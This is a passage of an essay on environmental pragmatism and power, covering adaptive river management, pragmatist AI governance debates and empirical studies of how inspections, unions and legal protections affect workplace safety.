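Norton connected environmental pragmatism with adaptive management, in which managers act, monitor the effects and revise what they do because nobody can predict how land and water will respond. Suppose trout are disappearing from two similar branches of a river, each with a plating works, and the cause could be nickel or warmer water.

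The managers first choose an action that will protect the fish and also help identify what is harming them. They halve the permitted nickel on the north branch for three years and leave the limit on the south branch alone. Each autumn they count young trout on both. If the count rises from 200 to 320 in the north and only from 210 to 220 in the south, nickel looks like the more probable cause, although two branches are a small sample. They then revise the policy, perhaps by extending the stricter limit to the south. If the trout decline equally on both branches, the managers look at temperature instead.

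Somebody has power at each step, starting with the choice of which branch goes without protection for three years. Counting trout suits the anglers, but families who eat mussels from the river would want the mussels tested for nickel. If the works takes the water samples, it can choose days when it is discharging little. If the managers need the owner's consent to change the limit, three years of good data may not be enough to change it. They could reduce this last problem by agreeing on a rule before the results come in, for example that the stricter limit will apply to both branches if the north gains at least fifty more trout than the south.

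The EPA tried something similar with small steel mills, although it was managing compliance rather than an ecosystem. Rechtschaffen describes how one regional office gave the mills six months to audit themselves and disclose any violations, under a policy that offered leniency to firms that did so. Inspectors would then visit every mill that had not done an audit. EPA staff told investigators they believed that this and similar initiatives had improved firms' attitudes, understanding and compliance. They also thought that combining enforcement with assistance was more cost-effective than using either alone. But they had not documented a measurable improvement in compliance rates.

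The mills did the first round of monitoring themselves, while the agency kept the power to inspect and decided what happened next. Staff of the agency that ran the initiatives gave the favourable verdict. People who lived near the mills play no part in Rechtschaffen's account. The agency had the authority to revise the programme but lacked the evidence to revise it well, because nobody could show whether more mills were obeying the law. It could have inspected a random sample of mills before and after the initiative, including some that had audited themselves.

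### Taking the problem as given

Some critics think that people who solve problems as they find them accept the arrangements that produced those problems. For example, river managers could do everything well, with independent sampling and a fair rule for changing waste limits, and still not ask why two private firms are allowed to use the river to carry away their waste.

In 1981 Robert Cox, a scholar of international relations, supplied the terms for this objection. He distinguished problem-solving theory, which is used to make existing institutions and power relations work smoothly while taking them as given, from critical theory, which is used to examine how they came about and whether they might be changing. He recognised that holding most things fixed lets people study a limited problem precisely, but he thought it also served those comfortable with what was held fixed. Eckersley (2002),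 in *Environmental pragmatism, ecocentrism, and deliberative democracy*, applied this distinction to environmental pragmatism.

This version of the charge can be made even against pragmatists who understand power. A river manager may know exactly how much influence the works has and still adjust its nickel limit without changing that influence. An ecocentrist, who believes that nature has value of its own, might add that the works and the anglers can settle their dispute without anyone representing the fish.

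Some pragmatists have invited the criticism that they are naive about power. Honnacker quotes Light's call for immediate policy solutions "compatible with current political or economic systems". She also reports Christopher Maboloc's fear that this approach works badly where institutions are weak or corrupt and vested interests shape policy. He argues that democracy suffers if officials there leave out debates about values and rely on cost-benefit analysis. But Shapiro and Glicksman give pragmatist reasons for rejecting cost-benefit analysis as the governing test, so Maboloc's complaint applies only to some pragmatists. Light's advice can also be sound when harm is immediate. For example, people drinking contaminated water now need a remedy that the present government can carry out.

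Minteer and Manning, in *Pragmatism in Environmental Ethics*, defend the school on democratic grounds, arguing that a democratic culture requires public deliberation and debate over alternative environmental ethics. On this view, citizens should discuss what the river is for, and officials should not leave values out to get a quick agreement. This answers the complaint about values well, but it answers Cox only if citizens may also decide what they discuss. If the managers hold a public hearing but allow questions only about the nickel limit, they have confined it to a safe issue, as Bachrach and Baratz would have predicted.

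Honnacker goes further and accepts much of the criticism. Environmental pragmatists wanted to make a practical difference, but global warming and species loss have worsened since the 1990s, so she thinks they have failed by their own standard. That standard is severe, because no school of philosophy has much control over emissions, and critical theorists would fail it too.

Honnacker wants to rebuild environmental pragmatism around meliorism, William James's view that people can improve the world but aren't certain to succeed. Pragmatists would stop treating efficiency as their leading principle and give up the idea that humans can master nature. The people affected would help decide what counts as a problem. Honnacker warns that a belief in designing a better world can go badly wrong. The pragmatist F. C. S. Schiller, for example, advocated eugenics and fascism as instruments of progress.

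Honnacker sees the environmental crisis as a problem with a whole way of life. She draws on the sociologist Kari Norgaard's study of a small Norwegian town, where people refused to face climate change because doing so threatened their sense of who they were. More information would not be enough to change that. Habits and surroundings also reinforce each other. People who see a car as a sign of prosperity build cities for cars, and then find it hard to get around without one. Honnacker wants philosophers to expose such loops by studying their history and criticising the beliefs that justify them. They might also help organise a bicycle rally or give a public lecture on freedom.

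This makes Cox's critical questions part of pragmatism itself, so it answers the charge in principle. But Honnacker also asks for slower decisions that include more people, and delay usually suits those who benefit from the status quo. If the plating works is allowed to keep discharging nickel during the discussion, its owner has a reason to prolong it. Honnacker would probably reply that people can act and deliberate at the same time, since she also endorses putting as many good responses as possible into practice without waiting for a perfect one. The managers could order the filter now and debate the future of the works later. The practices she proposes also seem better at changing beliefs than rules, and she admits that no single act of disruption will tip the system. A bicycle rally, for example, doesn't change the council's road budget unless enough members vote to change it.

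Cox's two kinds of theory can also help each other. Suppose an agency follows Glicksman and Shapiro's recommendation to publish an annual report on adjustments, and the report shows that three companies received 80 of the year's 100 waivers. The agency compiled the report to solve an administrative problem, but a critic can now ask how those three companies gained so much influence.

### Who chooses the tests for an algorithm

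In AI governance, Watson, Mökander and Floridi defend what they call sociotechnical pragmatism (*Competing narratives in AI ethics*, 2024). They contrast it with dogmatism, which treats technology as the solution to social problems, and with scepticism, which emphasises technology's harms and injustices. They present these as simplified types and say few people fully accept either. A pragmatist, on their account, judges a particular system by its purpose and by what would be used in its place. The alternative to an algorithm is often a bureaucracy with its own biases and few ways to correct a mistake.

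They also want people to face trade-offs openly. Suppose a benefits office is choosing between three computer programs that flag possible fraud. It compares how often each is right and how much more often each wrongly flags people from one ethnic group than from another.

| Program | Correct decisions | Gap in false accusations |
|---|---|---|
| A | 92 per cent | 8 percentage points |
| B | 89 per cent | 2 percentage points |
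| C | 88 per cent | 5 percentage points |

Program C is worse than B on both measures, so nobody has a reason to choose it on those grounds. Programs A and B are on the Pareto frontier, which means that one can improve on one measure only by doing worse on the other. Watson and his co-authors quote the computer scientists Michael Kearns and Aaron Roth, who say that anyone who picks a program on the frontier has implicitly decided how much fairness matters relative to error. An office that chooses A gives up six points of fairness for three points of accuracy, whether or not its managers say so. Putting the numbers in a table makes visible a value judgment that the office might otherwise have treated as a technical detail.

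But somebody also had to choose the table's columns. Watson and colleagues cite a survey that found 21 competing definitions of algorithmic fairness, and mathematicians have proved that several popular ones cannot all be satisfied at once except in trivial cases. If the office compared how often it investigates each group, instead of how often it wrongly accuses them, A might look fairer than B. Benefit claimants might care most about how long it takes to clear their names, which isn't in the table. They might also object to automated suspicion altogether.

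Watson and colleagues see at least part of this problem. They accept that an office may sometimes do better without the technology, and they say that perhaps the most important question to ask about a system is how users and the people whose data it processes can influence these choices. They mostly leave that question unanswered. They want developers to "give voice to different stakeholders", but a benefits claimant who is heard may still have no vote on which program the office buys.

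Their discussion of audits has a similar gap, because an auditor who finds that program A wrongly accuses too many people in one group can't make the office stop using it. They want independent auditors to check companies' claims, which would give others a basis for holding those companies to account. They also recognize commercial power, and pass on warnings that auditors may be lenient to keep their clients and that companies can choose a measure of fairness that makes a system look more ethical than it is. A regulator or a court would need the authority to stop the program's use, along with a source of evidence that the company does not control. Watson and colleagues support regulation and say that self-regulation by AI developers has proved ineffective so far, so their position allows for this.

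Watson and colleagues have less patience with critics who describe all social relations as unequal power. They say this view leaves the critics no grounds for calling one policy better than another. That is a reasonable objection to someone who denies that there are any facts, but it doesn't answer a narrower complaint by the researcher Abeba Birhane, whom they quote. She argues that when a computer system sorts people's behaviour into acceptable and unacceptable, a political decision passes as a technical one. A claimant could agree with her that labelling someone "suspicious" is a political decision and still believe that the office can count its false accusations. Watson and colleagues do distinguish mild scepticism from strong, and they value critics who bring problems to light. They also hope for broad coalitions between people worried about present risks and people worried about future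 ones, similar to the truce that Stix and Maas proposed.

### Waiting for evidence about AI

Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, build on this pragmatism. They compared one text from each of three groups in the debate about AI and found that each gives power to different people. The text from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, gives power to governments and experts who coordinate globally. The text by the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants to speed the technology up, gives it to entrepreneurs. The text from the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which is concerned with harms to marginalised communities, gives it to the communities affected. Like Cremer and Kemp, Oldenburg and Papyshev worry that warnings of catastrophe lead people to favour rule by experts over democratic debate.

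They also conclude that all three texts present the future as fixed unless people adopt the proposed remedy. One text per group is weak evidence, and the word "unless" weakens the conclusion. An engineer who says a bridge will collapse unless someone repairs it believes people can change the outcome.

Oldenburg and Papyshev propose that governments record the harms and benefits of AI systems, test policies on a small scale, hold public forums and revise the rules as evidence comes in. Their most concrete proposal is to make it easier to complain and obtain redress. They cite evidence that few AI incidents lead to compensation, and that those that do usually rely on other laws, such as intellectual property law. A right to redress would at least let a person harmed by a system start a case without waiting for an official to notice the harm.

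Oldenburg and Papyshev discuss the objection that entrenched interests and powerful companies could block pragmatic governance. They reply that the difficulty is real but can be overcome, and that pragmatic governance requires a change of mindset and institutional design. They suggest that governments could introduce transparency and consultation gradually, with help from civil society, universities and international organisations. This reply is the weakest part of their case. A company that would lose customers by disclosing its failures has good reason to resist even the first small step towards transparency, and they do not say who could compel it to take that step.

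They mostly take for granted the authority that their examples depend on. European lawmakers developed the General Data Protection Regulation through years of consultation and revised drafts, but they also treated privacy as a fundamental right. An official could not discard that right just because ignoring it saved money. South Korea adapted its response to COVID-19 as new figures arrived, and its government could organise testing and contact tracing quickly. A ministry that depends on AI companies for its incident figures would be in a much weaker position.

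In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), which Oldenburg and Papyshev cite, Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue that governments which demand too much evidence before acting will neglect some risks, and that calls for more evidence helped delay regulation of tobacco and fossil fuels. They want early regulation to help produce evidence. This fits Dewey's view that people learn by changing the conditions they study, and it deals with corporate power more directly, since a law can require a company to report what it knows.

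Oldenburg and Papyshev consider a related objection, that some catastrophes would leave nobody to learn from them. They reply that pragmatists can treat worst-case scenarios as hypotheses to test and debate. Their example is nuclear regulators, who revised their rules after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Fukushima and also modelled long-term risks. They concede that an AI catastrophe might allow no second attempt, and leave open whether the comparison with nuclear regulation holds.

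In the meantime, either the company or the regulator must carry the burden of proof. If a company may release a system until a regulator shows that it is dangerous, the company benefits from every gap in the evidence. If the company must first show that the system is safe enough, the regulator decides what counts as enough, and may keep a useful system from patients who need it. A pragmatist can compare the likely results of both rules, but one of them will already be in force during the comparison.

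## Whether attention to power makes people safer

If the critics are right about power, changing who can speak up, refuse a job or enforce a rule should change how many people get hurt. Researchers have looked for this effect in Californian firms, American coal mines, Bangladeshi clothing factories and elsewhere. Their main difficulty is that power also affects how many injuries are recorded.

### Injuries that nobody records

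Suppose 20 workers in a factory get hurt in a year, and half of them don't report it because they fear for their jobs. The factory then sets up a safety committee that can take the workers' side. The next year 16 workers get hurt, and three-quarters of them report it. Injuries have fallen by 20 per cent, but reported injuries have risen from 10 to 12, so a manager who relied on the reports might abolish the committee.

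Something similar happened in the United States in the late 1980s, when the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) fined a few large plants millions of dollars for poor record-keeping. According to Levine's 2012 testimony to Congress, the injury rates reported by very large manufacturing plants then more than doubled. The increase presumably came from fuller reporting rather than more injuries.

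If half of all injuries go unreported both before and after a change, the percentage fall in reports still matches the percentage fall in injuries. Boudreau (2024), in a supplement to *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law*, points out that misreporting biases a trial only if the treatment affects whether people tell the truth. A change in workers' power may well have that effect, so the most useful studies include outcomes that are hard to hide, such as amputations and deaths.

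### Inspections by lottery

Inspectors often visit a workplace because someone has just been hurt there, and injuries tend to fall after an unusually bad year anyway, so it is easy to credit an inspection with an improvement that would have happened without it. From 1996 to 2006, however, California's safety agency picked some firms in dangerous industries at random for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar ones that the agency had not picked.

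The study measured injuries using workers' compensation claims rather than the firms' own injury logs, because inspectors often order firms to keep fuller logs. Inspections reduced injuries by 9.4 per cent and the cost of claims by 26 per cent, and the improvement seemed to last at least five years.

A Department of Labor review rated this evidence "moderate". The agency chose the inspected firms at random, but the researchers lacked the full list it drew from and had to find comparison firms themselves. The two groups had similar injury trends before the inspections, which makes the comparison more credible. All the firms had a single site and at least ten employees, so the result may not apply to a large company. The study also found no sign that inspections harmed business, but its estimate for sales was consistent with anything from an 8.4 per cent fall to an 8.8 per cent rise.

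A larger study used a federal lottery covering 13,251 workplaces, most of them factories, warehouses and nursing homes with high injury rates. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by the study's funder, reports that selection for inspection reduced injuries involving days off work by 3 per cent over about four years. The p-value was 0.07, narrowly missing the usual standard for statistical significance. OSHA never inspected about a fifth of the selected workplaces in that time, and it inspected about a quarter of the others, so the 3 per cent figure probably understates the effect of an inspection.

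*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) gives a higher figure for the same programme, 9 per cent fewer serious injuries over five years, or 2.4 fewer per inspection. This estimate concerns an inspection itself and covers a longer period, but the researchers had committed in advance to the analysis behind the 3 per cent figure. Together with the Californian result, these estimates make a modest benefit seem more likely than none. It would also be cheap for the agency, since an inspection cost OSHA about $3,400, or roughly $1,400 per serious injury avoided on the higher estimate and $4,250 on the funder's estimate of 0.8 injuries per inspection.

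This evidence doesn't isolate the effect of power, because inspectors bring expertise as well as the threat of a fine. Levine accepts that firms may have responded to information or greater awareness. He also estimates that each Californian inspection saved employers and their insurers between $98,000 and $197,000. That figure relies on executives' guesses about indirect costs and leaves out what firms spent on repairs. If it is roughly right, some owners misjudged their own interests, unlike the owner of the row of presses, for whom the guards did not pay. An agency could separate the two explanations by sending some inspectors with the power to fine and others who could only give advice.

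### Unions in coal mines

The safety committees of the United Mine Workers of America had the power to inspect mines themselves, accompany government inspectors and, under one collective agreement, shut down a hazardous section in extreme cases. Yet most studies of the 1970s and 1980s found that union mines reported at least as many injuries as non-union mines.

Morantz (2013), in *Coal Mine Safety*, suspected that reporting was part of the reason. She studied 2,635 underground mines between 1993 and 2010, 355 of which had a union at some point, and adjusted for differences such as size, age, productivity and past injuries. She compared outcomes that are easy to leave out of the records with outcomes that are hard to hide.

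| Outcome | How easily it goes unreported | Union mines compared with similar non-union mines |
|---|---|---|
| Non-traumatic injuries, such as damage from repeated movements | Very easily | 35 per cent more |
| All injuries | Fairly easily | 15 per cent more |
| Traumatic injuries, such as fractures and amputations | Less easily | 24 per cent fewer |
| Deaths | Hardly ever | 65 per cent fewer |

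If unions had made mines more dangerous, deaths and amputations should have been more common too. If unions had affected only reporting, deaths should have been about equal in union and nonunion mines. Most likely, union miners suffered fewer serious injuries and reported more of the minor ones. An analyst who looked only at total injuries would have concluded that unions were bad for safety.

The size of the effect is uncertain. Only 75 of the 353 deaths were at union mines, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the reduction runs from 29 to 83 per cent. For traumatic injuries, it runs from 14 to 32 per cent.

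Unions were not assigned to mines at random, so union mines may have been safer for other reasons. Union miners tended to be older, for example, and Morantz had no data on experience or pay at each mine. She could have followed mines that gained or lost a union, but only about 6 per cent did, and more than half of those also went through an upheaval such as a long closure or a change of operator. But most scholars who have considered the question think dangerous mines are more likely to unionise, which would make the benefit of unions look smaller than it is. Other researchers cannot easily check the result, because the government agency that supplied the union data does not let Morantz share it.

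Among the largest quarter of mines, union mines had about 30 per cent fewer traumatic injuries than non-union mines, but there was no clear reduction in the smaller half. Morantz suggests that a small mine may struggle to keep a committee active or send someone round with every inspector. The gap in traumatic injuries also became clear only after 1998, so the earlier studies may have been partly right about their own period. Both findings may mean that a union's formal powers do little until it has the people and experience to use them.

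### Protection for people who complain

Most American employers can dismiss a worker for almost any reason. From the 1970s, courts in one state after another made an exception for workers who claimed compensation for an injury or reported unlawful conduct. In *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety*, Johnson, Schwab and Koval (2024) attribute 14 per cent of the decline in fatal injury rates between 1979 and 1994 to the spread of this exception.

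In a 2022 draft, Johnson and colleagues explain how they reached this kind of estimate. Because courts adopted the exception at different times, they could compare injury trends in states that had it with trends in states that did not yet have it. They measured injuries mainly by counting the inspections OSHA had to carry out after a death or an accident that hospitalised at least three workers. Injury rates fell by 11 to 13 per cent, mostly in the year after the courts acted. Before then, rates in the two groups of states had not been diverging. A court can create an exception only when a suitable case reaches it, so the timing was partly accidental, though not random.

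Many state legislatures also banned retaliation, with weaker results. Bans on firing people for claiming compensation had no detectable effect on average, and the evidence on whistleblower laws was mixed. These laws reduced injuries more where employers faced heavier penalties for breaking them. A poorly protected right therefore seems to have done little, like the contractor's right to refuse a job at the chemical plant. The court-made exception worked better among unionised employers, perhaps because unions tell members about their rights and help them make claims.

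Injuries can also rise when workers lose power. *When Labor Enforcement and Immigration Enforcement Collide* (Grittner and Johnson, 2021) examines Secure Communities, a local immigration enforcement programme. When a county joined, complaints to safety regulators fell substantially at workplaces with Hispanic workers, and injuries there rose. Grittner and Johnson think employers took less care once their workers were less willing to complain. Because the programme had nothing to do with machines or investigation manuals, this is unusually good evidence that workers' willingness to speak up can affect their safety.

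It also matters for where inspectors go. In an earlier version of the paper, Grittner and Johnson (2020) found that more hazardous workplaces usually produce more complaints, but that this relationship reverses where a larger share of the workers are Hispanic. An agency that chose inspection sites by complaints would miss some of the most dangerous ones.

### Committees in clothing factories

In 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed 1,134 garment workers. The government then required factories to have joint safety committees of workers and managers, and 29 multinational clothing buyers agreed to enforce the law on their suppliers. Boudreau worked with the buyers to test the committees in 84 factories with nearly 92,000 workers. The buyers first enforced the law in a randomly chosen half of the factories, where they provided a little training and monitored compliance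 closely for six months.

Like Morantz, Boudreau used several measures because she expected reporting to change. The factories with stronger committees scored 0.16 standard deviations higher on an index of physical safety and awareness. If the scores follow a bell curve, that would move an average factory from the 50th percentile to about the 56th. In the 62 factories with usable clinic records, the share of workers seeking medical care fell by 15 to 16 per cent. Official injury registers showed a slight increase, mostly in minor injuries.

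The effects were small, and the difference in physical safety was no longer statistically significant after nine or ten months. Most of the improvement came from better-managed factories. In badly managed ones, safety did not improve and workers reported lower job satisfaction. The trial wasn't suitable for measuring deaths or severe injuries.

Boudreau found signs that the committees worked by passing information between workers and managers, and little evidence that they gave workers more bargaining power. This looks more like Follett's power-with than a contest. But the cooperation began when large customers insisted on it. The factories had not set up effective committees on their own, and owners worried that workers who gained influence over safety might later demand higher wages.

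### Teaching juniors to speak up

Crew resource management is meant to get junior people to speak up without changing their place in the hierarchy. Airlines developed it for flight crews, and it later spread to hospitals, ships and oil platforms. It also covers skills such as leadership and keeping track of a changing situation.

Salas, Burke and colleagues reviewed 58 accounts of crew resource management training in aviation in *Team training in the skies* (2001), and found fairly encouraging results for trainees' learning and behaviour. Salas and his co-authors extended the review to other industries in *Does crew resource management training work?* (2006), which covered 28 accounts, and their conclusions were more cautious. Trainees generally liked the courses, but the effects on learning and behaviour were mixed, and the review could not establish whether the training had made anyone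 safer. A later meta-analysis by O'Connor, Campbell and colleagues, *Crew resource management training effectiveness*, combined 16 studies. Trainees rated the courses about 4 out of 5, but the meta-analysis measured reactions, attitudes, knowledge and behaviour, not accidents.

Accidents are hard to use as a measure because they are rare in these industries. Suppose a group of airlines expects one serious accident every two years. It trains all its crews and has only two accidents in the next ten years instead of five. Even if the training did nothing, the group would have about a one-in-eight chance of having two or fewer. An airline can get some evidence sooner by having a captain make a deliberate mistake in a simulator and counting how many first officers object, although someone who objects in a simulator may keep quiet on a real flight.

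The training also does little to reduce the risk of objecting. Dekker and Nyce's junior surgeons, for example, still depended on their seniors for recommendations. Laws against retaliatory firing made speaking up less risky without teaching anyone how to do it, and the evidence that they reduced injuries is much stronger than the evidence for the training. This doesn't show that the training fails. A hospital could test the two together by training all its junior staff and giving a random half of its departments promotion panels that exclude the candidates' immediate seniors.

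Rank also affects how safe people think their workplace is. For *Safety culture and power* (2020), Tear, Reader and colleagues surveyed 13,573 air traffic staff at 21 national providers. Managers viewed safety culture more favourably than frontline staff did. Staff views were also less favourable in countries with high power distance, where people tend to accept hierarchy and find it harder to challenge authority. The gap between managers and air traffic controllers was wider in those countries.

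The survey found that staff who fear authority gave less flattering answers, although one might have expected the opposite. Managers in steep hierarchies may hear less bad news, or the controllers may dislike their managers and rate everything lower. The survey measured perceptions, not collisions or near misses, so it cannot show that air travel is more dangerous in these countries. It does give a provider a reason not to rely on its managers' opinion of its safety.

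### Who thought of counting

These studies support the critics' concern about power. The evidence is strongest for inspections and legal protection, and weaker for unions. But the studies don't show that safety practitioners need a philosophy of power. Economists and lawyers found the effects using compensation claims, court dates and death records. A manager could read their results and protect people who report hazards without having a view on whether power is a possession or a process.

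The critics can answer that someone first had to think power worth measuring. The history of the coal mine data supports them. The federal mine safety agency recorded the body part, source and activity for every reported injury, but by the 1990s it had stopped collecting data on unions, and it did not keep its old records. Its database alone could not show whether a union made a difference, so Morantz had to get the union data from the Department of Energy. The first two studies of the 1970s had included union status only as a control variable in analyses of other questions.

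Theory also helped Boudreau interpret the injury registers. Economists' work on "voice", workers' ability to raise complaints instead of leaving, led her to expect that stronger committees would increase reporting. Without that expectation, she might have taken the extra entries as a sign of harm.

Still, people don't need a philosophy to think of the question. When the mine workers' union adopted its first constitution in 1890, three of its eleven points called for better safety and health. Its members did not need a theory to suspect that having more say would make them safer. Levine began studying inspections because he learned that California was inspecting randomly chosen firms. The idea that workers report more when they feel protected is also an ordinary hypothesis, which researchers would have to give up if the data contradicted it.

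A philosopher might suggest questions these researchers did not ask. None of the studies measured the kind of power Lukes described, which shapes what people want. A miner who is proud of taking risks may never complain, however well the law protects him. If a new law had no effect on miners like him, injury figures alone would not show why.

### One manual under two authorities

A direct test of the dispute would keep the investigation method the same and change who controls it. Boudreau's trial comes close, since investigating accidents was one of the committees' duties. But the committees also met more often and did more risk assessments, so her results cannot isolate the effect of joint investigation.

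In the new trial, every factory would use the same manual. In a random half, the plant manager would appoint the investigator, approve the findings and choose the remedy. In the other half, a committee with equal numbers of managers and elected workers would do all three. Both groups would have the same paid hours and budget for remedies. They would also have to interview the same number of operators, because otherwise a committee might do better only because it heard more about the machines.

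The organisers could test the value of philosophy at the same time. Half of the investigators in each group, again chosen at random, would take a two-day course on how forms and procedures allocate power. The others would take a two-day course on interviewing technique, so that extra training alone could not explain any difference.

Hospital and insurance records would supply the main outcome, the number of fractures, amputations and deaths. Independent inspectors could make unannounced visits to see whether the guards were on. The factories' own registers would be useful mainly for comparison with the hospital records, to show whether joint control had changed reporting.

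The trial would have to be large. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 10 per cent fall in serious injuries, it would need to record roughly 1,400 such injuries under each kind of control. If a typical factory has ten a year, the trial would need about 70 factories in each group for two years, and more in practice because factories differ. Testing whether the course works better under one kind of control than the other would require a still larger trial.

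If joint control reduced injuries and the course made no difference, the critics would be right about power but wrong that practitioners need philosophy. If the course reduced injuries even where the manager stayed in charge, Long would have good evidence that practitioners gain from examining the foundations of their methods. If neither had an effect, the result would be harder to interpret, because managers and committees might trace the same injuries to a delivery contract that neither group could change. The organisers should therefore ask every investigator to list the remedies they wanted but had no authority to order.
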